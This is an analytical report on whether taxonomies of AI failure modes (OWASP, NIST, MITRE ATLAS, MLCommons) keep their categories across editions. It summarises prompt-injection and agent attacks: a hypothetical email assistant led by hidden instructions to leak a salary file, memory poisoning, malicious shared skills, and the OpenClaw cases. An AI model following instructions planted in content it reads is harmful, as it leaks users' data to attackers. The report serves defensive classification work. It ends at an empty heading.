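# Whether Taxonomies of AI Failure Modes Stay Stable as Capabilities Change

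## What these taxonomies sort and what it means for one to stay stable

A taxonomy of AI failure modes is a set of named categories, often arranged in levels, with rules for placing cases in them. A failure mode is a recurring way an AI system causes harm or does what it should not, with or without an attacker. Researchers, companies and standards bodies publish these taxonomies so that developers know what to test for and people use the same word for the same kind of incident when they report it. Many maintainers revise their lists, and each published version is an edition. The systems also change between editions. Models that once only produced text now browse the web, run programs and send messages. Whether the old categories still work after such a change depends partly on what it means for a category to stay stable.

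The UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) require the categories at each level to be mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, so that every case belongs in exactly one category. Several AI taxonomies let categories overlap. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write AI safety standards, allows an item to belong to more than one category. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which sorts failures in long tasks, presents its seven categories as dimensions of behaviour that can occur together. Overlap makes it harder to notice when a taxonomy is going out of date, because a case that no longer fits one category may still fit another.

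### Three families of list

Catalogues of prompt attacks sort ways of misusing the text a model reads. A jailbreak is an input, such as a forbidden request framed as a scene in a novel, that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an input that overrides the instructions an application gave its model. It is indirect when it arrives in outside content, such as a web page a user asks the model to summarise.

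Hazard categories are classes of harm, such as violent crime or privacy violation. Developers use them to filter a model's outputs and to build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases for scoring systems. If a chatbot gives a stranger someone's home address, that counts as a privacy violation no matter how the stranger got the chatbot to do it.

Agent risks are the newest family. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps, as well as producing text. One example in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) is memory poisoning, in which an attacker inserts a single instruction into the memory that an agent keeps between sessions, and the agent follows it in later sessions. Microsoft revised its list after a year of red teaming, meaning authorised attempts to find a system's weaknesses by making it fail.

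### One incident, sorted five ways

Suppose a firm gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their email, searches shared files and sends replies. An outsider emails an employee a message with hidden instructions. When the employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, it follows the hidden instructions, finds a file of salaries and sends it to the outsider.

This is an indirect prompt injection if sorted by technique, an attack on the file store behind the assistant if sorted by target, and a privacy violation if sorted by harm. Someone sorting by cause would point to a missing check, since the assistant could send files out of the firm without anyone's approval. Someone sorting by the ability the failure requires would group it with failures of systems that can search and send files, because a chatbot without tools could have read the same instructions but would have had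 no file to leak.

Published taxonomies mix these bases. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by type of system, stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index lists indirect prompt injection under three goals (disrupting a system, corrupting its output, breaching privacy), with the same identifier each time. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for checking what agents do, classifies failures by how the agent failed, what harm could result and what caused the risk. Even on the first of these bases, the leaked file fits both "Unauthorized Information Disclosure" and "Unconfirmed or Over-privileged Action".

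The family a case belongs to can be just as unclear. In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) separate security, which protects the system, from safety, which protects people from the system, but observe that a prompt injection can start as a security problem and end by exposing personal data. Gipiškis and colleagues distinguish harms that come from what an AI system can do from harms that come from what it does badly, and concede that the boundary is sometimes unclear. The leaked file fits both categories, because the assistant could search and send but couldn't tell its employer's instructions from a stranger's.

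Some of these labels may go out of date faster than others. "Privacy violation" would have applied to a clerk who mailed the same salary list to a rival in 1950, but "indirect prompt injection" makes sense only for systems that can mistake the material they process for instructions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that because AI is developing so quickly, risks should be described along several dimensions instead of in fixed categories, and cites psychiatric diagnosis as one precedent.

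### What maintainers change between editions

In this report, a category is obsolete when the cases it was made for no longer occur or no longer matter. Few of the edits that maintainers make involve a category becoming obsolete in this sense.

| Edit | What happens | Does an old category become obsolete? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | A new category appears | No. The old list was incomplete, but its categories still work |
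| Deletion | A category goes and nothing replaces it | Yes, if its cases no longer occur or matter. No, if it was a duplicate or a mistake |
| Split | Two or more categories replace one | In part. The subject survives, but the old category had become too coarse |
| Merger | One category absorbs another | Usually not. A distinction disappears and the cases remain |
| Renaming | The label changes and the cases stay the same | No |
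| Widened definition | A category takes in cases that its old wording left out | In part. The old boundary had gone out of date |
| Changed rank | A category moves up or down the list | No |

Older security catalogues have terms for retiring entries. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that intruders use against computer systems. The notes to its April release, *Updates* (2026), call an entry "revoked" when another entry replaces it and "deprecated" when nothing does. That release split one top-level category, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. It also revoked nine techniques used against industrial control systems and replaced them with subdivisions of broader techniques. For example, Default Credentials is now under Insecure Credentials. Someone counting removed entries would record nine losses, although the catalogue still covers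 all nine subjects.

Categories are often renamed and widened at the same time. MITRE's *Updates* (2018) set the rule that a new name, or a broader or narrower definition, is a major change to a technique, while new examples and references are minor. MITRE's *Updates* (2022) recorded that "Indicator Removal on Host" became "Indicator Removal" so that it would also cover what intruders do in cloud systems.

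Changes in rank matter least for a taxonomy's stability, though they look dramatic. OWASP, a community project on software security, publishes a ranked list of ten risks for applications built on language models. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories but changed the rank of eight, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

Adding categories to a taxonomy can take very little work if its maintainers plan for it. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) gives each of its seven categories and 20 subcategories a numbered identifier, and new ones can be added without changing the tests that use the taxonomy.

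A category's official status is a poor substitute for comparing editions. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of flaws in software and hardware, labels the status of its entries. MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2026) defines an "obsolete" entry as still valid but no longer relevant, a "deprecated" one as removed from the list, probably because it was a duplicate or an error, and a "stable" one as unlikely to change significantly. But the CWE/CAPEC team announced that it would hide these labels from its entry pages because it had not updated them consistently and they had caused confusion.

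### Retention, coverage and drift

Retention is the share of an old edition's categories that survive in the next one. Suppose a list has ten categories, and in the new edition the maintainers keep six, merge three into other categories and drop one. Under a strict rule, only the six that are still separate categories count, so retention is 60%. Under a lenient rule, the three merged categories also count, so retention is 90%. If two of the six were broadened to absorb those three, only four kept their original definitions, and a rule that requires unchanged definitions would put retention at 40%.

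The choice of rule greatly affects how long the list appears to last. If the two editions are two years apart and categories disappear at a constant rate, strict retention is the square root of 0.6, or about 77% a year, and half the list is gone in under three years. Lenient retention is about 95% a year, and losing half the list takes about 13 years. Two editions are far too few to establish a constant rate, so these numbers only illustrate how much the two rules' results can differ. Neither rule is correct for every purpose. A team with thousands of test cases labelled under the old edition probably needs the strict figure, since each merger means relabelling. The lenient figure is more useful for someone who wants to know whether the old dangers are still dangers.

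Computing either figure requires a crosswalk, a table that matches old categories to new ones. The UN Statistics Division calls this table a correspondence and requires one between versions of the same international classification. Matches can be one-to-one (a category kept), one-to-many (a split), many-to-one (a merger) or many-to-many, and some categories may have no equivalent. If a taxonomy's maintainers don't publish a crosswalk, whoever measures retention has to build one, and the result will depend partly on that person's judgement.

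Retention also ignores additions. If the maintainers of the invented list had added fifty categories, it would still be 60% or 90%.

Coverage, the share of new cases that fit an existing category other than "other", captures some of what retention misses. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that warns chatbot users of risks as they arise. Three annotators applied the tool's taxonomy to 100 real conversations, making 300 judgements in all. They marked 111 issues and put four of them under "other", so coverage was 96.4%. In the tool's field study, a language model sorted the issues and labelled 1.4% of them "other". These figures suggest that the taxonomy fits the chatbots of its day well, but they are little evidence of how well it would fit later systems. Testing that would require applying the same unrevised taxonomy to new cases from those systems.

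High coverage is also easy to get. A list with two categories, "harm with an attacker" and "harm without an attacker", would cover every AI incident of the next century, but it would give a developer almost no help in deciding what to test or which defence to build. In information theory, the label a case receives from a list of *k* categories carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information. This maximum is zero for one category, one bit for two and about 3.3 bits for ten, and the label carries less when most cases fall into the same category. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list's granularity, which is how finely it divides its subject. CWE makes granularity explicit with levels that run from the very abstract "pillar" to the "variant", which is tied to a certain type of product. Its "base" level is mostly independent of any particular technology but detailed enough to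 suggest specific methods of detection and prevention.

A list can score well on both measures even when the cases in its categories have changed completely. Drift is change over time in the cases that fall under a category whose name stays the same. A category called "data leak" might once have covered chatbots that recited private passages from their training data, and now cover agents that send out salary files. The name is the same and "other" is still empty, but a filter built for the first kind of case is unlikely to catch the second.

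Meroño-Peñuela, Guéret and Schlobach (2015) give a more exact account in *Release Early, Release Often*, a study of how web vocabularies change between versions. They divide the meaning of a concept into three parts: its label, its intension (the properties that define it) and its extension (the cases it covers). Each can change without the others. To decide whether an old and a new concept are the same, they divide the defining properties into rigid and non-rigid, and require only the rigid ones to match. In those terms, drift is a change of extension under a constant label. Read literally, their definition would make a single new case a change, so every category in use drifts a little, but the drift matters only if the newer cases call for different tests or defences.

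The problem is much older than AI. *Temporal Concept Drift and Alignment* (2022) describes how researchers traced the concept "eugenics" through library classifications such as the Dewey Decimal System.

### Five reasons for a revision

Maintainers revise a list for at least five reasons, and only one of them bears directly on whether taxonomies survive changes in capability.

A new model ability can directly lead to a change in a taxonomy. Microsoft added a category for attacks through what an agent sees on a screen because agents that operate graphical interfaces had moved from research into production, and the taxonomy's first edition had no dedicated coverage for them.

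A second reason is that people deploy models in new ways. Microsoft also cites the spread of open-source agent software and of a common protocol for connecting models to outside tools. Such changes can expose a model to new attacks even if it has not become more capable.

Better defences can eliminate the cases in a category, or appear to. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's commentary, takes the low incident count for prompt injection as a sign that defences are working, but warns against treating the risk as solved. Deleting a category on such evidence would be a mistake, because the cases could return as soon as the defences lapsed.

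Better data is a fourth reason. OWASP (2026) describes its new edition as based on thousands of real incidents. In 2018, MITRE merged its entries for two hacking groups after further reporting raised its confidence that the groups overlapped.

The last is institutional choice. In the same 2018 release, MITRE collapsed one of its tables for mobile devices into a single category to match the format of the rest of the catalogue, although nothing about the attacks had changed.

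A single revision often has several of these causes. NIST said it restructured the generative AI part of its taxonomy to reflect both recent developments in the technology and how businesses use it. A rough way to separate the effects of capability and deployment is to imagine the older model in the newer setting. A much weaker model connected to the same mailbox could probably have leaked the same salary file, which suggests that deployment is the cause. But firms give models access to their mailboxes because models have become good enough to manage them, so capability is often an indirect cause.

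Some revision would happen even if models' capabilities didn't change. Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues list triggers that apply to any catalogue, in which maintainers merge a category with its only subcategory, split one that has grown too full, or remove one that nobody consults. They trained classifiers on past versions of 139 web vocabularies to predict which concepts would change next, using only each concept's place in the structure and the number of items filed under it. They reported F-measures (a combined score for precision and completeness, where 1 is perfect) of 0.79 to 0.93. The item counts reflect events outside the vocabulary, so these scores don't prove that revision is only routine maintenance. But they give a reason to expect some turnover in any list, and to compare an AI taxonomy's losses with that background turnover before attributing them to new capabilities.

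## Successive editions of attack lists from OWASP, NIST and MITRE

The most direct evidence on whether categories are kept from one edition to the next comes from lists that the same maintainers have revised. OWASP has published three editions of its list for applications built on language models, and NIST has published two editions of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and now revises it every month.

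### The OWASP list, entry by entry

OWASP published the first edition of its list in August 2023, the second in November 2024 (labelled 2025) and the third in August 2026. Each edition has ten entries. The table matches entries across editions by subject and gives each entry's rank.

| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | 1. Prompt Injection | 1. Prompt Injection | Same name; wider scope in 2026 |
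| 2. Insecure Output Handling | 5. Improper Output Handling | 10. Improper Output Handling | Renamed in 2025; wider scope in 2026 |
| 3. Training Data Poisoning | 4. Data and Model Poisoning | 5. Data and Model Poisoning | Renamed and widened in 2025 |
| 4. Model Denial of Service | 10. Unbounded Consumption | 6. Unbounded Consumption | Recast around cost |
| 5. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 3. Supply Chain | 4. Supply Chain | Shorter name |
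| 6. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | Same name |
| 7. Insecure Plugin Design | none | none | Absorbed, mostly by Excessive Agency |
| 8. Excessive Agency | 6. Excessive Agency | 3. Excessive Agency | Same name |
| 9. Overreliance | 9. Misinformation | 7. Misinformation | Recast around the model's errors |
| 10. Model Theft | none | none | Absorbed in part by Unbounded Consumption |
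| none | 7. System Prompt Leakage | 8. Hidden Context Exposure | Added in 2025; renamed and widened in 2026 |
| none | 8. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Added in 2025 |

Six of the first ten entries are easy to find in the second edition, three of them under edited names. The other four are harder to match. Insecure Plugin Design covered badly built add-ons that connected a chatbot to other services. The second edition covers much of the same problem under Excessive Agency, the entry for models that have more tools, permissions or independence than their task needs. Misinformation replaced Overreliance, shifting the focus from people who trust wrong answers to the wrong answers themselves. Model Denial of Service, in which an attacker floods a model with requests, became Unbounded Consumption, which also covers attacks that run up the owner's bill.

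Model Theft is the hardest entry to place. Real Python counts it as dropped, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) includes model cloning among the harms under Unbounded Consumption, since someone who can query a model without limit can train a copy on its answers. The 2023 entry also covered thieves who break in and copy the model's files, which no longer clearly fits any entry in the list. This kind of theft is still a danger, but ordinary computer security already deals with it.

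Both additions followed from the way people were building applications in 2024 and did not depend on more capable models. Many developers had put passwords or access rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, assuming users would never see it. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up relevant documents in a database and passes them to the model along with the user's question.

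### Retention under different rules

Under the strict rule, retention from 2023 to 2025 was 60%, or 80% if Misinformation and Unbounded Consumption count as continuations of the entries they replaced. Under the lenient rule, it was 100%, or 90% if one accepts Real Python's view of model theft. From 2025 to 2026, retention was 100% under both rules.

All ten categories in the 2025 edition survived the 20 months to the next one, while companies moved from chatbots to agents and reasoning models came into wide use. At a loss of 40% in about 15 months, or roughly a third of the list each year, only about five would have survived.

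How far turnover fell depends on the rule for counting losses. OWASP could have lost any of ten categories at each revision. If four losses occurred at random among those twenty chances, all four would occur in the first revision about 4% of the time (210 ways out of 4,845). With two losses the figure is 24%, so the fall could easily be luck. Under the lenient rule there was at most one loss, so turnover hardly fell at all. Even the 4% makes the fall look more significant than it is, because maintainers settle a list as a whole and the losses therefore aren't independent.

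Retention in 2026 is very different, at around 30%, if an entry counts as retained only when its definition is unchanged. Invicti describes the new scope of each entry and presents about seven of the ten as including new cases or framings. Prompt Injection now covers instructions that an attacker plants in an agent's stored memory. Data and Model Poisoning includes attacks that subvert fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. Hidden Context Exposure replaces System Prompt Leakage and extends to everything the model receives that the user doesn't see, such as descriptions of its tools. The figure is rough because some of the widening is a change of emphasis. For example, Invicti presents instructions hidden in images as part of the expansion of Prompt Injection, but the 2025 entry had already mentioned them.

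The OWASP document also grew longer while keeping the same ten headings. The security-testing firm Citadelo (2026) reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the document went from 46 pages to 122.

Some of the new text describes real drift. According to Invicti, the 2025 Misinformation entry was mostly about users who trust a fluent answer too much. Invicti's example for 2026 is a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, which an engineer then spends three hours investigating. A warning label on the chat window might have helped the overly trusting user, but it wouldn't help the engineer. Citadelo reports that OWASP now recommends checking a model's claims before any system acts on them.

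Unbounded Consumption has also drifted, and new model abilities are a direct cause. Reasoning models do much more computing before they answer, so one cleverly written request can cost the owner far more than it costs the attacker. Limiting the number of requests, the standard defence against denial of service, doesn't stop this. In its revised entry, OWASP calls for limits on spending and on the amount of text a model processes.

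The Excessive Agency category changed less than its rise in rank suggests. Citadelo found that OWASP's recommended defences had changed little since 2025, because the root problems were still too many functions, too many permissions and too little human approval. An email summariser that can also send mail has excessive agency whether its model dates from 2023 or 2026.

### Did the agentic list keep the older one stable?

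One explanation for the low turnover in 2026 is that OWASP put the new risks in a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. The 2026 edition of the older list is the first to draw a boundary between the two. According to Invicti, the older list covers models used as components inside an application, and the agentic list covers models that act, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions.

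This explanation is plausible because the older list has a fixed length. OWASP can add a category to a top ten only by removing one or merging two, and the agentic list gave it ten more places. Ten of the two lists' twenty entries did not exist when the 2025 edition came out, but someone who looked only at the older list would conclude that OWASP's view of AI risk had barely changed in 20 months.

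But the older list has more to do with agents than it did before, so agent risks have not simply moved to the other list. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third. The revised entries on prompt injection, misinformation and consumption all describe what happens when a model can act, and the consumption entry recommends circuit breakers that stop an agent from running in loops. OWASP also added cross-references to the agentic list under Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption, which would be unnecessary if the two lists covered separate risks.

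The security company Mend.io (2026) writes in its own *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that OWASP chose to consolidate categories rather than add new ones, and it approves of that choice. This account fits the evidence better. OWASP probably added nothing to the older list in 2026 because of the agentic list, while the old categories survived mainly because OWASP broadened them.

OWASP's selection method also favoured the existing categories. Practitioners' votes made up three quarters of each entry's score, and incident records made up the rest. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. A different weighting could therefore have removed the list's best-known category and lowered strict retention to 90%, even if the attacks had not changed. Voters may also favour risks they already have names for, which would make any list chosen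 this way more stable than the risks it covers.

Finally, first editions probably need more correction than later ones. OWASP wrote the 2023 list less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, when few companies had run a language model in production. Two of the four categories later dropped from it were reworded versions of a subject that stayed, which looks more like editing than a response to new attacks. Two revisions are too few to separate this effect from the others.

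### NIST's two editions

NIST's taxonomy has a different design, and its upper levels changed very little. Vassilev and colleagues published the first edition, labelled 2023, in January 2024 and the second in March 2025. Both classify attacks along the same five dimensions. Three of these, the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, also apply to crimes that don't involve AI, such as burglary, so it isn't surprising that they didn't change in 14 months.

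Below that level, the two halves of the taxonomy changed by different amounts. One half covers predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, such as spam filters. The first edition's table of contents lists four kinds of poisoning attack and four kinds of privacy attack on these systems, and all eight are in the second edition. The other half covers generative AI, and in the first edition it has seven headings for particular attacks. In the second edition, three of these headings keep much the same wording, one is split into two, and one has a broader name. The other two attacks, deserialization and abuse, no longer have headings.

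Headings are a crude measure, but the contrast suggests that categories for an older and slower-moving technology last longer. Researchers had studied attacks on spam filters since the 2000s, while research on attacks against generative models was much newer and the models were still changing quickly.

NIST dropped the heading on deserialization because it had narrowed its scope, although the attack still worked. Deserialization is the step in which a program loads a saved model from a file, and some file formats let an attacker hide code that runs during loading. The 2025 edition limits its supply chain section to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, which this one doesn't. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a presentation about the new edition that NIST's lead author gave that spring, still describes how several common model formats let an attacker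 run code in this way.

The heading on abuse disappeared for a different reason. The first edition gave attackers of generative AI a fourth goal, "abuse", in addition to the three they share with attackers of predictive AI. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* (2024) describes abuse as turning AI tools into weapons that generate malicious content. The second edition calls the fourth goal "misuse" and defines it as getting around a system owner's technical restrictions on its use. These definitions cover different cases. A criminal who writes phishing emails with an unrestricted model commits abuse but not misuse, because there are no restrictions to get around.

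In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues call the misuse category new in the sense that it has no counterpart in predictive AI. Someone who read only that edition could easily mistake it for an addition since 2023. Readers could make the same mistake about supply chain attacks, because Vassilev's presentation includes them among the updates for 2025 even though the first edition already had a section on them.

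The other notable change of name was from "direct prompt injection" to "direct prompting attacks". The new term covers any attack by the person using the model, including jailbreaks, and keeps direct prompt injection as the subset in which the user's instructions override the developer's. The index to the same edition still calls the broader category "Prompt Injection", with the same identifier that the main text gives to direct prompting attacks. The identifier is therefore more reliable than the name for matching this edition to a later one. NIST introduced the identifiers in 2025. According to Vassilev, this was partly so that companies could build products that check compliance against them.

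The one clear addition to the second edition is a short section on the security of agents. It starts and ends on page 54, which it shares with a section on benchmarks, and no index entry has "agent" in its name. In the presentation, Vassilev explains that agents are vulnerable to the attacks that already apply to generative AI, such as direct and indirect prompt injection, and that their tools create further risks, such as an attacker using the agent to run code or steal data. So NIST expected agents to increase the danger from existing categories of attack more than to require new ones. Vassilev also describes security research on agents as being at an early stage, so the section may be short partly because there was little to cover.

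NIST announced in March 2025 that it planned to update the taxonomy every year, but by December 2026 its page for the 2025 edition still mentioned no successor. The long life of the current categories is therefore weak evidence that they still fit, because categories persist in an unrevised taxonomy whether or not they fit.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's ATLAS is the longest of the three lists and the only one that can grow freely. It groups attacks by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it. Each tactic has techniques, which are ways of achieving that aim, and some techniques have sub-techniques.

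| Version | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

The first row comes from MITRE's 2021 release notes and the second from its September 2025 release notes. The third comes from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI that cites MITRE's changelog.

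MITRE has described additions for 2026 but has not given a new total. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a joint project with 16 companies, which ended with the April release. Because the project began in 2024, some of these additions may already be in the 2025 totals, so adding 45 to the last row could count them twice.

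The number of techniques in MITRE's list almost tripled between 2021 and late 2025, while the number of tactics hardly changed. The tactics themselves may still have changed, since an addition can cancel out a removal in the total. But there is reason to expect them to last, because MITRE took 14 of the original 16 from ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions, and those 14 describe aims that intruders had long before language models existed.

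MITRE took more than four years to go from 30 to 66 techniques, then added 18 more in about two months. Its September 2025 notes list 15 new techniques and sub-techniques and no removals. Eleven of the 15 have "AI Agent" in their names. The one renaming changed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", ten months after OWASP removed plugins from its own headings.

So strict retention for that release was 100%, as it was for OWASP's list in 2026, but OWASP kept its categories by broadening them, whereas MITRE kept its techniques and added new entries for the new cases. MITRE could do this because its catalogue isn't limited to ten entries. As a result, users must search a much longer list. The closest MITRE has come to fixing this is a field called "technique maturity", which it introduced in the September release.

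The field records the strength of the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means researchers have made the technique work in an academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter report that the ATLAS website now has a filter for these levels, so a company with little time can start with attacks that have already happened.

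This lets MITRE list a speculative attack early and upgrade it later, without moving or renaming the category. A technique can rise from feasible to realized but never fall, because each level records something that has happened at least once. If better defences made an attack useless, its rating would stay the same, so the field helps readers find techniques that have become important but not ones that no longer are.

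### The OpenClaw investigation

In early 2026, MITRE had a chance to compare its catalogue with a new kind of system, OpenClaw. It is open-source agent software that can carry out tasks on a user's own machine and accounts without continuous supervision. Users extend it with "skills", add-ons that other people write and share. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation*, published on 9 February 2026, examined four cases reported or demonstrated between 25 January and 3 February.

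In the first case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet and used them to read passwords for connected services. In the second, researchers published a skill with hidden malicious instructions and exploited weaknesses in the sharing site to make the skill look trustworthy. Users downloaded it more than 4,000 times within an hour. In the third, one click on a link could give an attacker control of the user's computer. In the last, the security company HiddenLayer used instructions on a web page to make the agent follow further commands from a remote server.

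MITRE reported seven new techniques that it described as unique to OpenClaw, but its table of techniques doesn't mark which seven these are. Six of the techniques in the table, including poisoning an agent's memory and changing its configuration, match additions or extensions from the September 2025 release. MITRE names direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of an agent's tools and changes to its configuration as common across the cases, and ATLAS had entries for all of these before the investigation began.

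This is a fairly good result for the older categories, though the test was small and run by the people who wrote them. An analyst with the autumn 2025 edition could have described a large part of each attack, but much of that description would have depended on the September additions. Without them, the analyst would have had entries for prompt injection and compromised plugins, but no separate entries for poisoned memory or altered agent settings.

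The investigation also shows how a catalogue can end up with more categories than there are distinct weaknesses. MITRE gives the same description of OpenClaw's weakness for three techniques, "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application", "Drive-by Compromise" and "LLM Prompt Injection". In all three, the agent carries out instructions contained in search results, messages or skills. MITRE lists the first two under the tactic of gaining access and the third under execution. The distinction helps someone reconstructing the stages of an attack, but a developer has only one problem to fix, and two of the mitigations MITRE suggests are the same for all three.

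An attack can be named before anyone knows how to stop it. MITRE lists the mitigation as still under investigation for three techniques in the table, including "Modify AI Agent Configuration", which had been in the catalogue since September.

Most of the weaknesses MITRE describes come from how people deployed OpenClaw. The same agent handled untrusted material and had full access to files and passwords, its memory didn't distinguish the user's commands from text copied from the web, and it could take destructive actions without approval. As with the leaked salary file, a less capable model with the same access would probably have failed the same way.

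### What an edition history records

Within about 18 months, NIST, MITRE and OWASP dealt with agents in three different ways. NIST gave the subject part of a page and no index entry of its own. MITRE added 11 entries about agents in a single release. OWASP broadened several existing entries and published a second list. The attacks were broadly the same for all three, so most of the difference must come from how long the maintainers allow a list to be, who contributes to it, and whether they count an old attack on a new system as a new attack.

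Contributors shape these lists more than readers might notice. MITRE developed the 15 entries it added in September 2025 with Zenity, a company that specialises in securing agents. Agents were an obvious subject that autumn, but a partner with a different speciality might have produced different entries. A category may also be missing only because nobody has proposed it.

An edition history can show when a maintainer decided that a subject deserved its own category and which names people stopped using. It can't establish how often an attack occurs or whether it still works. Deserialization attacks, for example, persist even though they are absent from NIST's second edition. To show whether a list has become outdated, someone independent of the maintainers would have to test how well the old edition covers recent attacks. Among these three histories, the OpenClaw investigation comes closest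 to such a test, but it had only four cases, and MITRE was free to add categories as it went.

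## Successive editions of hazard categories and severe-risk categories

Hazard categories are named for harms, unlike most entries in the OWASP, NIST and MITRE lists. Harms such as murder, fraud and libel are much older than language models, so these categories should last longer. MLCommons and Meta have each published several editions of a hazard taxonomy, which makes it possible to check this. AI companies and the EU also keep short lists of severe risks for the most capable models, and those lists have changed more than the hazard taxonomies.

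### MLCommons: 13 categories, then 12

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities known for its benchmarks of computing speed. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presented its first hazard taxonomy, which took ten weeks to write and has 13 categories. The trial benchmark had tests for seven of them: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. Specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content did not yet have tests.

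Each category had to cover activity that most countries treat as illegal, or that poses a heightened risk to society or to individuals. None of these criteria refers to what a model can do, so there is little reason to change the list as models improve. Vidgen and colleagues nevertheless expected the taxonomy to need frequent updating, because AI safety was changing so fast.

MLCommons released the full benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 categories. Elections had moved into Specialised Advice, which also covers financial, health and legal matters, and the other 12 names remained with trivial changes of wording. Strict retention is therefore 92%, and lenient retention is 100%. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). A later MLCommons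 page, *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, still lists 12 categories, although the benchmarks had expanded to cover Chinese, jailbreaks and prompts with images. Vidgen and colleagues had thought that images might require a category for graphic violence.

MLCommons updated the benchmark often but mostly kept the same categories. The examples inside them changed more. In version 0.5, the subcategories of non-violent crime range from theft to fake goods and don't include hacking, while AILuminate lists cybercrime there. AILuminate also adds cruelty to animals to violent crimes and no longer names prostitution among sex-related crimes. Models were getting better at hacking in 2024, which could explain the addition of cybercrime but not of cruelty to animals. Neither edition's examples are exhaustive, so any one of these edits may mean little.

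AILuminate sends a chatbot a single prompt and grades a single reply. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the benchmark therefore leaves out hazards that need a longer context, such as bias.

### What the elections merger changed

The merger affected what the benchmark measures. Vidgen and colleagues had given election misinformation as an example of a heightened risk to society. In AILuminate, a reply about voting fails if it gives advice without a disclaimer, and annotators ignore whether the advice is true. A chatbot that gave the wrong polling date would therefore pass if it told users to check with an official source.

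Elections was plausibly merged into Specialised Advice because the same rule about disclaimers applies equally to all four subjects and doesn't require annotators to check facts. But a separate category would have had its own grade and 1,000 prompts in each of AILuminate's two datasets. Elections now shares that grade and those prompts with finance, health and law. If the companies that wrote the prompts divided them evenly among the subjects, about 250 in each dataset concern elections, and a model that handles them badly could still get a respectable grade for Specialised Advice.

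The merger also moved elections into a group of "contextual" hazards. Ghosh and colleagues let people who apply the standard leave out any of these hazards that aren't relevant, though an official AILuminate test must still include every category. The lenient figure of 100% doesn't reflect any of this.

AILuminate can't show much about coverage either, because MLCommons commissions its test cases to fit the categories. MLCommons's suppliers wrote the same number of prompts for each of the 12 categories, and in scoring, MLCommons assumes that a bad reply belongs to the same category as the prompt that produced it, so no case can end up under "other". If chatbots began to cause a new kind of harm, the benchmark wouldn't register it until somebody proposed a category for it.

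### Privacy when the system can act

Privacy, one of the surviving categories, can miss violations committed by agents. Under AILuminate's definition, a reply violates privacy if it contains sensitive information that isn't public. If an assistant emailed a salary file to an outsider but told its user only that it had dealt with the morning's mail, its reply would not count as a violation.

MLCommons has responded with a separate list, as OWASP did for agents. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes the first draft, published on 1 October 2026. The draft lists 25 numbered ways agents mishandle personal information, grouped into five domains, and adds a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the harm. MLCommons plans to build benchmarks based on it in 2027. The working group reasons that agents can compromise privacy "even when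 their direct responses are secure".

Here the harm has stayed the same, but the evidence of it is now in the system's actions rather than its replies. The draft builds partly on legal scholar Daniel Solove's 2006 taxonomy of privacy harms, so that older account was evidently still considered usable. But agents required a much finer division of the ways the harm can happen, and one of the twelve categories for chatbots became 25 entries for agents.

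### Llama Guard's categories and guidelines

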